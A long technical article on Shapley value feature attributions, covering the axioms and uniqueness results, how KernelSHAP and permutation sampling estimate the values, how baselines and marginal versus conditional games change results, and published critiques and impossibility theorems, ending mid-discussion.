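# Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling: efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property in approximate Shapley attributions

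## Shapley values, their axioms and why they must be estimated

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to one output of a model. The features might be the entries on a loan application, the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Shapley values are among the most widely used feature attributions. They come from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups of players can achieve together. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, and machine-learning researchers later applied them to models by treating features as players.

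People choose Shapley values largely because they are the only way of dividing a model's output among its features that satisfies a few plausible axioms. For most models, exact Shapley values are impractical to compute because the work doubles with each added feature. Software therefore estimates them from a random sample, and the estimates do not automatically satisfy the axioms. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) studies the two popular estimators: KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression, and permutation sampling, which adds the features one at a time in random orders.

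### From a model to a game

For a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the obvious attribution gives feature $i$ the amount $\beta_i x_i$. Even this involves a choice, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, because it compares the feature's value with zero rather than some other value. A deep network has no single coefficient per feature, and the many attribution methods devised for such models often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, cite an experiment on pre-2025 models in which six methods explained the same predictions and the median rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5. Since there is no ground truth to settle such disagreements, one way forward is to specify in advance what properties a good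 attribution must satisfy, as game theory had already done for a related problem.

To apply Shapley values to a model, we first have to define the model as a game. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of $D$ whose features count as present. The game is the function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and reference values replace the rest. Changing the reference values changes the game, and therefore the attributions. Chen and colleagues compare this to a company in which $v(S)$ is the day's profit when only the employees in $S$ come to work. The problem is how to pay each employee, given the profit for every possible set of employees.

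The running example is a game small enough to solve by hand. A model takes four yes-or-no features and returns 1 if the first three are all "yes", and 0 otherwise. The fourth feature has no effect on the output. The input to explain has "yes" for all four features, and the reference value for each feature is "no". Then $v(S) = 1$ if the coalition $S$ contains features 1, 2 and 3, and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise.

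### The Shapley formula in two forms

Shapley's RAND Corporation paper *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If players join one by one in a random order, with all orders equally likely, a player's value is the average change in $v$ when that player joins.

One of Shapley's examples is a market in which a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose one trader has a right glove and two others have a left glove each. If the traders arrive one at a time, the owner of the right glove completes a pair unless that trader comes first, which happens in a third of the possible orders. The right glove's owner therefore has a Shapley value of 2/3 of a dollar. The two owners of left gloves split the rest equally, so each gets 1/6 of a dollar.

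Written for features, with $P_i^\pi$ for the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, this is the permutation form of the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\right].$$

Many orders put the same features ahead of $i$, and collecting them gives the subset form:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

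The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. Those members can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining $d-|S|-1$ features in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways after it. Each coalition size has the same total weight, $1/d$, however many coalitions have that size. With 20 features, the empty coalition has the same weight as the combined total for all 92,378 coalitions of size nine that exclude $i$.

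In the running example, adding feature 1 to a coalition changes the output only if features 2 and 3 are already present. There are two such coalitions, $\{2,3\}$ with weight $2!\,1!/4! = 1/12$ and $\{2,3,4\}$ with weight $3!\,0!/4! = 1/4$, so feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for features 2 and 3. Feature 4 never changes the output, so its value is 0. The permutation form gives the same values with slightly less arithmetic. In each of the 24 orders, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the last of features 1, 2 and 3 is added, and that feature is credited with the full change. Each of the three is last in 8 orders. The exact Shapley values are therefore (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

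### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

An attribution rule assigns to every game $v$ a list $\phi_1(v), \dots, \phi_d(v)$. The usual modern statement has four axioms for such a rule.

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the output with all features present minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
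- The dummy property: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Additivity: for any two games $v$ and $w$ on the same features, $\phi_i(v+w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only the rule given by the formulas above satisfies all of these conditions. His paper combined them into three axioms, which Sobolev sets out in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*. The efficiency axiom there applies to any coalition $T$ for which features outside $T$ never affect the value, and it requires the members of $T$ to share exactly $v(T)$. When $T$ contains all the features, this is efficiency in the modern sense. The axiom also gives a dummy feature nothing, because the other features form such a coalition and already share the whole total.

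The proof shows what each axiom does. It starts with a unanimity game, whose value is 1 when every feature in a certain group $R$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $R$ are dummies and get 0, while those inside $R$ are interchangeable and get equal amounts by symmetry. By efficiency those amounts sum to 1, so each is $1/|R|$. (The running example is the unanimity game for $R = \{1,2,3\}$, so its values follow from the axioms without a formula.) The same reasoning applies if the 1 is replaced by any other amount. Every game is a sum of these scaled unanimity games, so additivity determines its values too.

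A three-player game from Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, shows the last step. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 4 alone. The pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ are worth 3, 5 and 7, and all three together are worth 8. Each group is worth the sum of its players' individual values, plus one extra unit when players 2 and 3 are both present. So the game splits into four pieces: 1 for player 1, 2 for player 2, 4 for player 3, and 1 for the pair $\{2,3\}$, which players 2 and 3 share equally. The Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5.

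Shapley's theorem covered only superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by joining. A game derived from a neural network need not be superadditive, since two features can each raise the output alone but cancel when both are present. Feature attribution therefore needs the more general result in Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975), which gave a simpler proof that holds for all games.

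None of the four axioms is spare. Drop any one of them and other rules become possible, as the running example illustrates:

| Rule | Result in the running example | Axiom the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | none |
| Change in output along the fixed order 1, 2, 3, 4 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all features | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | dummy property |
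| Unweighted average of a feature's contributions to all coalitions (the Banzhaf value) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0) | efficiency |
| Equal shares for all features that are not dummies | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | additivity |

The rule in the bottom row returns exactly the Shapley values for this game, but it fails on others. For the three players above, it gives 8/3 each, while the Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5. We therefore can't tell from a single correct-looking list of numbers which rule produced it.

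*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a given game even when they are imposed only on that game's subgames (the same game played with only some of the players) and the games obtained by adding and subtracting them, rather than on all possible games. The uniqueness argument still needs a rule that works across a family of games, but for a user with one model and one prediction, that family can be built entirely from the model.

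### Other names for the same conditions

Here, "dummy" means that a feature that never adds anything receives zero. Some authors use the word for a wider condition, that a feature that always adds the same amount receives exactly that amount. For example, player 1 in the three-player game always adds 1 and receives 1. Gevaert and Saeys use "dummy" for the wider condition and "null" for the case where the amount is zero, and they note that the literature often uses the two words interchangeably. "Symmetry" also has two uses. It can mean that interchangeable features receive equal attributions, or it can mean the stronger condition, also called anonymity, that relabelling the features only relabels the attributions.

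Machine learning's vocabulary for Shapley values comes mostly from Lundberg and Lee (2017), whose paper *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and KernelSHAP. They state three properties.

Local accuracy is another name for efficiency, the property that a base value $\phi_0$ plus all the attributions equals the model's output. The SHAP software also calls this property "additivity", but it is unrelated to the additivity axiom.

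Missingness resembles the dummy property but is a different condition. As Lundberg and Lee define it, a feature that is absent from the input being explained gets zero. In the running example every feature is present, so missingness does not apply and cannot by itself guarantee that feature 4 gets zero. Later writers have blurred this distinction. For example, *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) lists missingness among the SHAP properties but states the dummy condition under that name.

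Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its attribution in the first model is at least as large. This corresponds to what the economist H. Peyton Young called strong monotonicity. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) restates Young's 1985 theorem that the Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry. Additivity and the dummy property need not be assumed, because they follow from these three. A dummy feature contributes zero to every coalition, as it would in a game whose output never changes, so consistency gives it the same attribution in both games. In the unchanging game, symmetry makes all attributions equal and efficiency makes them sum to zero, so each one is zero.

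Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their theorem, claiming that it is redundant in their setting, but this is wrong for the properties as they state them. A counterexample is the rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes. Its attributions sum correctly, and it can give absent features zero. It is also consistent, because if all of a feature's contributions grow, so does the one the rule uses. Yet it returns (0, 0, 1, 0) for three interchangeable features and a dummy. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) accordingly matches a restricted form of consistency to Young's strong monotonicity and treats symmetry as a separate condition. Without symmetry, the other properties allow a whole class of rules, one for each way of assigning probabilities to the orders. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which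 deliberately drops symmetry to rank some players ahead of others, notes that all of these "random-order values" keep efficiency, linearity and the dummy property. The Shapley value is the member of the class that treats all orders alike. This matters for estimation because a sampler that has drawn only a few orders has in effect weighted the orders unequally.

### The cost of an exact answer

Both formulas need $v(S)$ for every coalition, and $d$ features have $2^d$ coalitions. The running example has 16 coalitions, but 20 features give 1,048,576 and 30 give more than a billion. At a thousandth of a second per evaluation, explaining a single prediction would take about 17 minutes with 20 features and 12 days with 30. The permutation form needs the same evaluations, because its $d!$ orders pass through the same coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich note that the regression form behind KernelSHAP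 is equivalent to the other two and has the same computational burden when $d$ is large.

Shapley values are easier to compute for models with special structure. For a linear model with independent features, they can be calculated directly from the coefficients, and fast algorithms exist for decision trees. General neural networks have no such shortcut. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes random sampling as the standard approach for this reason, with budgets typically far below $2^d$ evaluations. In practice, attributions are therefore usually estimated from a tiny fraction of the possible feature coalitions.

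### What it means for an estimate to satisfy an axiom

An axiom is a statement about a rule applied to a game. The Shapley formula always gives the same answer for the same game. An estimate also depends on a random draw, so two runs on the same model and input can give different numbers, and it becomes unclear what "satisfies symmetry" should mean. A property can hold at three levels of strength, which differ in how useful they are to someone who has only the output of one run.

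- In every run: KernelSHAP fits its regression under the constraint that the attributions sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, so each estimate it returns satisfies efficiency, whichever coalitions the sampler happened to draw.
- On average: one random order in the running example gives all the credit to feature 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, so every single result violates symmetry although the expected value, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), satisfies it.
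- In the limit: for symmetry and the dummy property, KernelSHAP with randomly drawn coalitions has a guarantee only as the sample grows without bound, because, as Mayer and Wüthrich show, its estimates converge to the exact values but one cannot call them unbiased, since any finite sample has some chance of leaving the regression without a unique solution.

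## Choosing the game, and what the axioms then say about the network

The axioms constrain how an attribution rule treats a game $v$ and do not refer to the network $f$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this undercuts the uniqueness theorem, because one network can reasonably be turned into a game in several ways, and each game has its own unique Shapley values. A property of $f$, such as not depending on some feature, need not carry over to $v$.

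Anyone who computes Shapley values therefore chooses, before sampling coalitions, which reference values stand in for missing features, whether those values depend on the features still present, which output number to explain, and what counts as one feature. Together these choices determine which features are dummies and which are interchangeable.

### Baselines and background data

In the simplest game, all reference values come from a single input, the baseline $b$, so $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$. A feature is a dummy in this game if changing it from its baseline value to its actual value never changes the output, whichever other features have their actual values. Any feature that the network does not depend on is therefore a dummy.

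A feature whose actual value equals its baseline value also gets zero, because switching between the two changes nothing. If the reference value of feature 1 in the running example changes from "no" to "yes", the game depends only on features 2 and 3, and the Shapley values become (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), even though the model still returns 0 whenever feature 1 is "no". With an all-black baseline image, every black pixel gets zero, even if the network recognises an object by its black outline.

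Sundararajan and Najmi use this effect in explaining loan refusals. They suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features such as age, because someone refused a loan mostly wants to hear about things they can change. Age then gets an attribution of zero, which is fine as long as nobody reads it as evidence that the model ignores age.

The dummy property guarantees that every dummy feature gets a zero attribution, but a feature that is not a dummy can also get zero if its contributions cancel. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) consider the function $w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at the input (3, 4). With the baseline (2, 3), the two features share the output $w$ equally. With the baseline (1, 1), feature $p$ gets $-w$ and feature $q$ gets 0. Adding $q$ first changes the output by $-3w$ and adding it second changes it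 by $+3w$, so its average contribution is zero.

Ren and colleagues also tried to measure how well different baselines remove a feature. They divided small images into an 8-by-8 grid of patches, masked patches at random, and compared the interactions between patches before and after. Their measure rises when old interactions survive the masking or new ones appear, so lower is better. On 20 handwritten digits it was 1.17 for a zero baseline, 0.30 for the mean pixel value and 0.42 for a blurred copy of the image. On 20 colour photographs the scores were 0.66, 0.80 and 0.73. The zero baseline was therefore the worst of the three on the digits but the best on the photographs, which is a good reason not to trust any default baseline. A baseline that they trained to minimise interactions scored 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs, partly because they define the right baseline as the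 one that gives the simplest set of interactions.

Using background data means averaging the output over many reference inputs instead of using a single baseline. By additivity, the resulting Shapley values are the averages of the single-baseline ones, so a feature that the network does not depend on still gets zero. However, two features can get different attributions even when the network is symmetric in them and their values are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example $f = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. If feature 1 equals 2 in 90% of cases and feature 2 equals 2 in 10% of cases, the attributions at the input (2, 2) are 0.1 for feature 1 and 0.9 for feature 2.

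Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the result makes sense, because a value further from its average explains more of the output's distance from the average output. They also point out that the two features are not interchangeable in the game. Here $v(\{1\})$ is 3.1 and $v(\{2\})$ is 3.9. Even when the network treats two features alike, they are interchangeable only if their actual values and their reference values also match.

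The game also depends on how the software samples the background data. It can fill in all missing features from the same background row, or draw each from a separate row. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example $f = x_1 x_2$ with data in which both features are 0 or both are 1, equally often. The average output is 1/2 with whole rows and 1/4 with separate draws, so the attributions at the input (1, 1) sum to 1/2 in the first game and 3/4 in the second.

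### Marginal and conditional replacement

The choice that has caused the most argument is whether replacement values should take account of the features still present. Marginal replacement ignores them and draws the missing features as they occur in the data overall:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

Conditional replacement draws the missing features as they occur among cases that share the values in $S$:

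$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent. An example adapted from Janzing and colleagues shows how much they can differ. A network computes $f = x_1$ and does not use $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 1 or −1 equally often, so their mean is 0. The input to explain is (1, 1).

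| Features present | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The games differ only when feature 2 is present alone. Marginal replacement sets feature 1 to 1 or −1 at random, so the output averages 0. Conditional replacement sets feature 1 to 1, because feature 1 must be 1 whenever feature 2 is, so the output is 1. Feature 2 is therefore a dummy in the marginal game. In the conditional game it is interchangeable with feature 1, so symmetry and efficiency give each feature 1/2. Both attributions satisfy every axiom exactly, but the conditional one gives half the credit to a feature that the network ignores.

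### The dispute over ignored features

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations among the features in the outside world. To find the effect of an input, one sets it by hand and leaves the others as they were, which causal theory calls an intervention. The average output under such an intervention is exactly the marginal $v(S)$, and computing it requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones only as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues regard the approximation as the correct definition and attempts to improve on it as a mistake.

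They support the argument with linear models, where they take a feature's true attribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Across 1,000 random runs, marginal Shapley values came closer to this standard than conditional ones, on both simulated data and smartphone motion recordings. But a defender of conditional replacement would not accept the standard, since it assumes that a feature with a zero coefficient should get zero attribution.

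Sundararajan and Najmi raise a more practical objection. Estimating the conditional game by averaging the network's output over training examples that match the input on the features in $S$ can produce attributions unrelated to how the network uses the features. Suppose every value in the input is unique in the training data. Then whichever feature comes first, the only matching example is the input itself, so the estimate is already $f(x)$. Each feature comes first equally often, so all of them get equal shares whatever the network computes. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had zero coefficients, but this method gave them non-zero attributions. A tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten attributions identical.

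The argument for conditional replacement is that it can expose discrimination through proxies. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of redlining, in which a lender discriminates by neighbourhood instead of by race. A model without race as an input can still treat applicants differently by race through a correlated feature, and an auditor may want an attribution that reveals this. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, in which an auditor sees credit assigned to a protected feature and wrongly concludes that the model uses it. The two concerns are compatible, because marginal replacement can show that a model does not use a feature directly but cannot rule out its use of a proxy.

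Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, call the two aims "true to the model" and "true to the data". They prefer the second when the purpose is to learn about the world, such as finding risk factors for a disease. When features depend on one another, different formulas can give the same predictions. In the copied-feature example, networks that compute $x_1$, $x_2$ or $(x_1+x_2)/2$ give identical outputs for every input that can occur. Marginal replacement gives these networks the attributions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), while conditional replacement gives (1/2, 1/2) for all three.

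Marginal replacement can distinguish these networks only by evaluating them on inputs such as (1, −1), which never occur. Kumar and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, because training does little to constrain a network's behaviour on such inputs, so it may be arbitrary. They give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two, a relation that almost every marginal replacement breaks. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations looked fair.

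Conditional replacement has its own drawback, which Kumar and colleagues show by adding a redundant feature. Suppose $f = x_A x_B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Each gets 1/2. Now add a feature $C$ that always equals $B$. The conditional game becomes the glove market from the previous section, with $A$ as the right glove, so $A$ rises to 2/3 while $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. The network and its predictions haven't changed, yet $A$ now appears four times as important as $B$. With marginal replacement, $A$ and $B$ would still get 1/2 each and $C$ would get 0.

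Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two games a "catch-22". The conditional game is also harder to compute. Marginal replacement needs only background rows, while conditional replacement needs a separate distribution for each coalition, and data are often too sparse to estimate these. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model $f = 10x_2$, two independent features and 100 samples, one of them an outlier at (5, 1). No other sample has $x_1$ near 5, so the estimated output given $x_1 = 5$ is the outlier's own output, 10. The average output is close to 0, so each feature gets about 5, although the true conditional values are 0 and 10. Smoothing the data or assuming a distribution reduces this error but introduces another, and Zhao and colleagues show a trade-off between the two errors.

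Marginal replacement is therefore the better default for someone who wants to know what a network computes, as long as they remember that part of the answer comes from unrealistic inputs. Conditional replacement suits questions about what can be inferred from the inputs, if the data are rich enough to estimate the conditional distribution.

Neither choice guarantees that a feature unrelated to the real-world target gets zero attribution. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise, $x_2$ is the same noise alone, and the network computes $x_1 - x_2$. Feature 2 has no association with the signal, but the network can't recover the signal without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that give suppressors credit.

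Questions about real-world causes need another definition. *Null importance* (2026) calls a feature causally null if forcing it to different values would leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged. *cc-Shapley* (2026) applies a related idea to attribution, using the expected outcome when the other features are set by intervention rather than just observed. This generally requires a causal model of the world. Marginal replacement doesn't, because it describes only the program's behavior.

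### Which output, and which features

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Sarpong and Commey use the logit in their survey, and Ren and colleagues use log-odds, but many users want to explain a probability. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* notes that, because of efficiency, the attributions are on the same scale as the output.

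With two classes and a single baseline, the probability rises whenever the log-odds rise, so the same features are dummies and the same features are interchangeable on either scale. The attributions still differ, and even their order can change. For three features, the gap between the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 is

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\right] + \tfrac12\left[v(\{1,3\}) - v(\{2,3\})\right].$$

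Suppose the log-odds for these four coalitions are 1, 0, 4 and 6. Feature 2 then has the larger Shapley value, by 0.5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.731, 0.500, 0.982 and 0.998, and with these feature 1 has the larger value, by about 0.11. The order reverses because the large increase in log-odds from 4 to 6 hardly changes a probability that is already close to 1.

With more than two classes, the choice between logit and probability can even change which features are dummies. A feature that raises the "wolf" logit and leaves the "dog" logit unchanged is a dummy if the output is the "dog" logit, but not if the output is the probability of "dog", which falls as the "wolf" logit rises.

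The last choice is what to treat as a single feature. Explaining an image pixel by pixel involves thousands of features, so software often masks blocks of pixels together. A user can also mask words or sentences instead of single tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A group is a dummy if masking all of it at once never changes the output, even if its members are not dummies. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the features get attributions of 1 and −1 separately but 0 as a group.

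Grouping also changes the attributions of features outside the group. If features 1 and 2 in the running example form one group, that group and feature 3 become interchangeable, so each gets 1/2, whereas feature 3 had 1/3 before. To get a group total without changing the game, one can add the members' separate attributions, which gives 2/3 here. *Forecasting adverse surgical events* takes this approach for medical signals made up of many measurements, because sums, unlike averages, preserve efficiency.

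### Why the game must be a fixed function

So far each coalition has had one value. Efficiency depends on this. If features join in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, their contributions are

$$[v(\{3\}) - v(\emptyset)] + [v(\{1,3\}) - v(\{3\})] + [v(\{1,3,4\}) - v(\{1,3\})] + [v(D) - v(\{1,3,4\})].$$

Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. The terms no longer cancel if evaluating the same coalition twice can return different numbers. This happens with language models, which normally sample their output, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

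Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, a paper from November 2025, work out what this does to the axioms. They treat parts of a prompt as features, query the model with each coalition of parts, and take $v(S)$ to be the similarity between the resulting answer and the answer to the full prompt. They compare four procedures:

- The cached version queries the model once per coalition and reuses the stored result.
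- The freshly sampled version queries the model again every time the formula needs a value.
- The sliding-window version computes Shapley values within small groups of neighbouring features, always keeps the features outside the window, and averages over the windows that contain a feature.
- The leave-one-out version removes one feature at a time from the full prompt.

The first three results columns below give Naudot and colleagues' verdicts. The last shows the result of applying each procedure to the running example, with windows of two features and a deterministic model.

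| Procedure | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy property | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached | yes | yes | yes | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) |
| Freshly sampled | no | yes, conditionally | yes, conditionally | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes | (1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 0) |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | (1, 1, 1, 0) |

Fresh sampling breaks efficiency because the intermediate values do not cancel. For symmetry, Naudot and colleagues show that two features get equal attributions if their sampled values match in every coalition. For the dummy property, they show that a feature gets zero if adding it never changes a sampled value. These conditions will rarely hold when the values are random. Suppose every evaluation in the running example carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Feature 4 has no effect on the model, yet its attribution has a standard deviation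 of about 0.058, even after every coalition has been evaluated.

Caching does not reduce that error, because the formula for any one feature uses each coalition's value only once, so stored and fresh draws produce the same spread. Caching does make the game fixed, so the errors of different features add up consistently. The axioms hold exactly for that game, but a part of the prompt that has no influence on the model's answers is usually not a dummy in it, because the draws with and without that part differ by chance. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is. They also consider averaging several answers per coalition, which reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency if the formula draws a new average each time. Storing the averages would reduce the noise and restore efficiency.

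The sliding window fails for a different reason, since it changes the game even when the model is deterministic. In the window containing features 3 and 4, features 1 and 2 are always present, so feature 3 gets credit for the whole output. Feature 1 appears in only one window, where it shares the credit with feature 2. So interchangeable features get different amounts depending on their position, and the amounts sum to 1.75 instead of 1. Leave-one-out gives interchangeable features equal credit, but it gives full credit to each of the three essential features, for a total of 3.

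In return, these two procedures need much less computation. Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for diagnoses from lists of four to ten symptoms. As the number of symptoms increased, running time grew exponentially for the cached and freshly sampled versions and roughly linearly for the other two. Cached attributions agreed most steadily with the freshly sampled ones, leave-one-out attributions fluctuated most, and those from a three-symptom window fell in between. The freshly sampled values served as the standard but are noisy, so the experiment measures agreement between methods more than accuracy.

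### Boolean classifiers and logical relevance

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) criticises Shapley values even when the game is fixed and the computation is exact. It uses classifiers simple enough to analyse by logic. A set of features settles a prediction if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a settling set from which no feature can be dropped, and irrelevant otherwise. The objection is that irrelevant features can get nonzero Shapley values and relevant features can get zero.

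Suppose a classifier returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$ or $x_2 = 0$, and we want to explain its output of 1 at the input (1, 1). Feature 1's value guarantees this output by itself, while feature 2 is irrelevant because its value of 1 does nothing to guarantee it. Let $v(S)$ be the average output over all equally likely values of the features missing from $S$. Then $v$ is 3/4 for no features, 1 for feature 1, 1/2 for feature 2 and 1 for both, so the Shapley values are 3/8 for feature 1 and −1/8 for the irrelevant feature 2.

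In the opposite failure, a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero. This happens at the input (1, 1, 1) for a classifier that returns $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. Feature 1 is relevant because fixing features 1 and 2 determines the prediction, while fixing either alone does not. But the Shapley values are (0, 3/8, 1/8), because adding feature 1 to a coalition raises its value if the coalition contains feature 2 but not feature 3, lowers it by the same amount if it contains feature 3 but not feature 2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

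Huang and Marques-Silva's follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), describes worse combinations, including classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. Switching between marginal and conditional replacement does not change the attributions in the two examples above, because the features are independent and the two games are therefore the same.

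A defender can reply that the values correctly measure contributions to the average output. In the first example, learning that $x_2 = 1$ lowers that average from 3/4 to 1/2, so feature 2's negative contribution is accurate. The axioms still hold for the game of averages, in which feature 2 is not a dummy. The objection is then to interpreting a Shapley value as a measure of what guaranteed this particular prediction.

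Later proposals accept the criticism and change the game while keeping Shapley's formula. One natural choice is to set $v(S) = 1$ if the features in $S$ settle the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature is then always a dummy, because if adding it turned a coalition that does not settle the prediction into one that does, some smallest settling set would contain it, and it would be relevant. A relevant feature always gets a positive attribution, because it completes at least one settling set and adding a feature can never undo one. The attributions in the two examples become (1, 0) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). However, each $v(S)$ now requires a guarantee about all possible values of the missing features, which is much harder to compute for a large network than an average over some background rows. The counterexamples prove only that such failures exist, not how often they occur in trained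 networks.

### What an attribution predicts about changes to the input

Kumar and colleagues use a single-feature example to show how a Shapley value can mislead people who want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Let $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, with $x$ normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so the attribution is 2. Someone at $x = 1$ might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the score further, but the function peaks there, so any change in $x$ lowers the score.

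Kumar and colleagues also question what the attributions mean when a model multiplies features together. If $f$ is the product of $d$ independent features with mean 0, only the full coalition has a non-zero value under averaging, and every feature gets $f(x)/d$, however large or small its value. They trace the problem partly to the additivity axiom, which suits additive models but is less justified for others. But they acknowledge that without this axiom, a method could give equal shares to all features that are not dummies, which would be almost useless for explaining a linear model.

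In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a theorem about the problem of predicting changes. It applies to methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is efficiency measured against the average output over the baseline distribution. Linearity, as they define it, requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own baseline values. SHAP with marginal replacement has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the network's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

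The theorem also requires some of the baseline distribution to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in any specified way inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it, a condition that neural networks of moderate size satisfy.

In the one-feature case of the proof, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. We can give that average any value by changing $f$ farther from $x$, while leaving it unchanged near $x$. So every behaviour near $x$ is compatible with every attribution. For instance, a function that rises through $x$ and one that falls through $x$ can have the same attribution.

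Bilodeau and colleagues state their conclusion in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling. The test has a success rate for each behaviour, measured on the model with that behaviour for which the test does worst. They prove that the two rates sum to at most 1, which tossing a coin would also achieve.

This worst-case result shows that an attribution carries no guarantee about local behaviour, but attributions may still be informative for some networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues add two kinds of evidence about typical cases. One is a proof that, for the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline and $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

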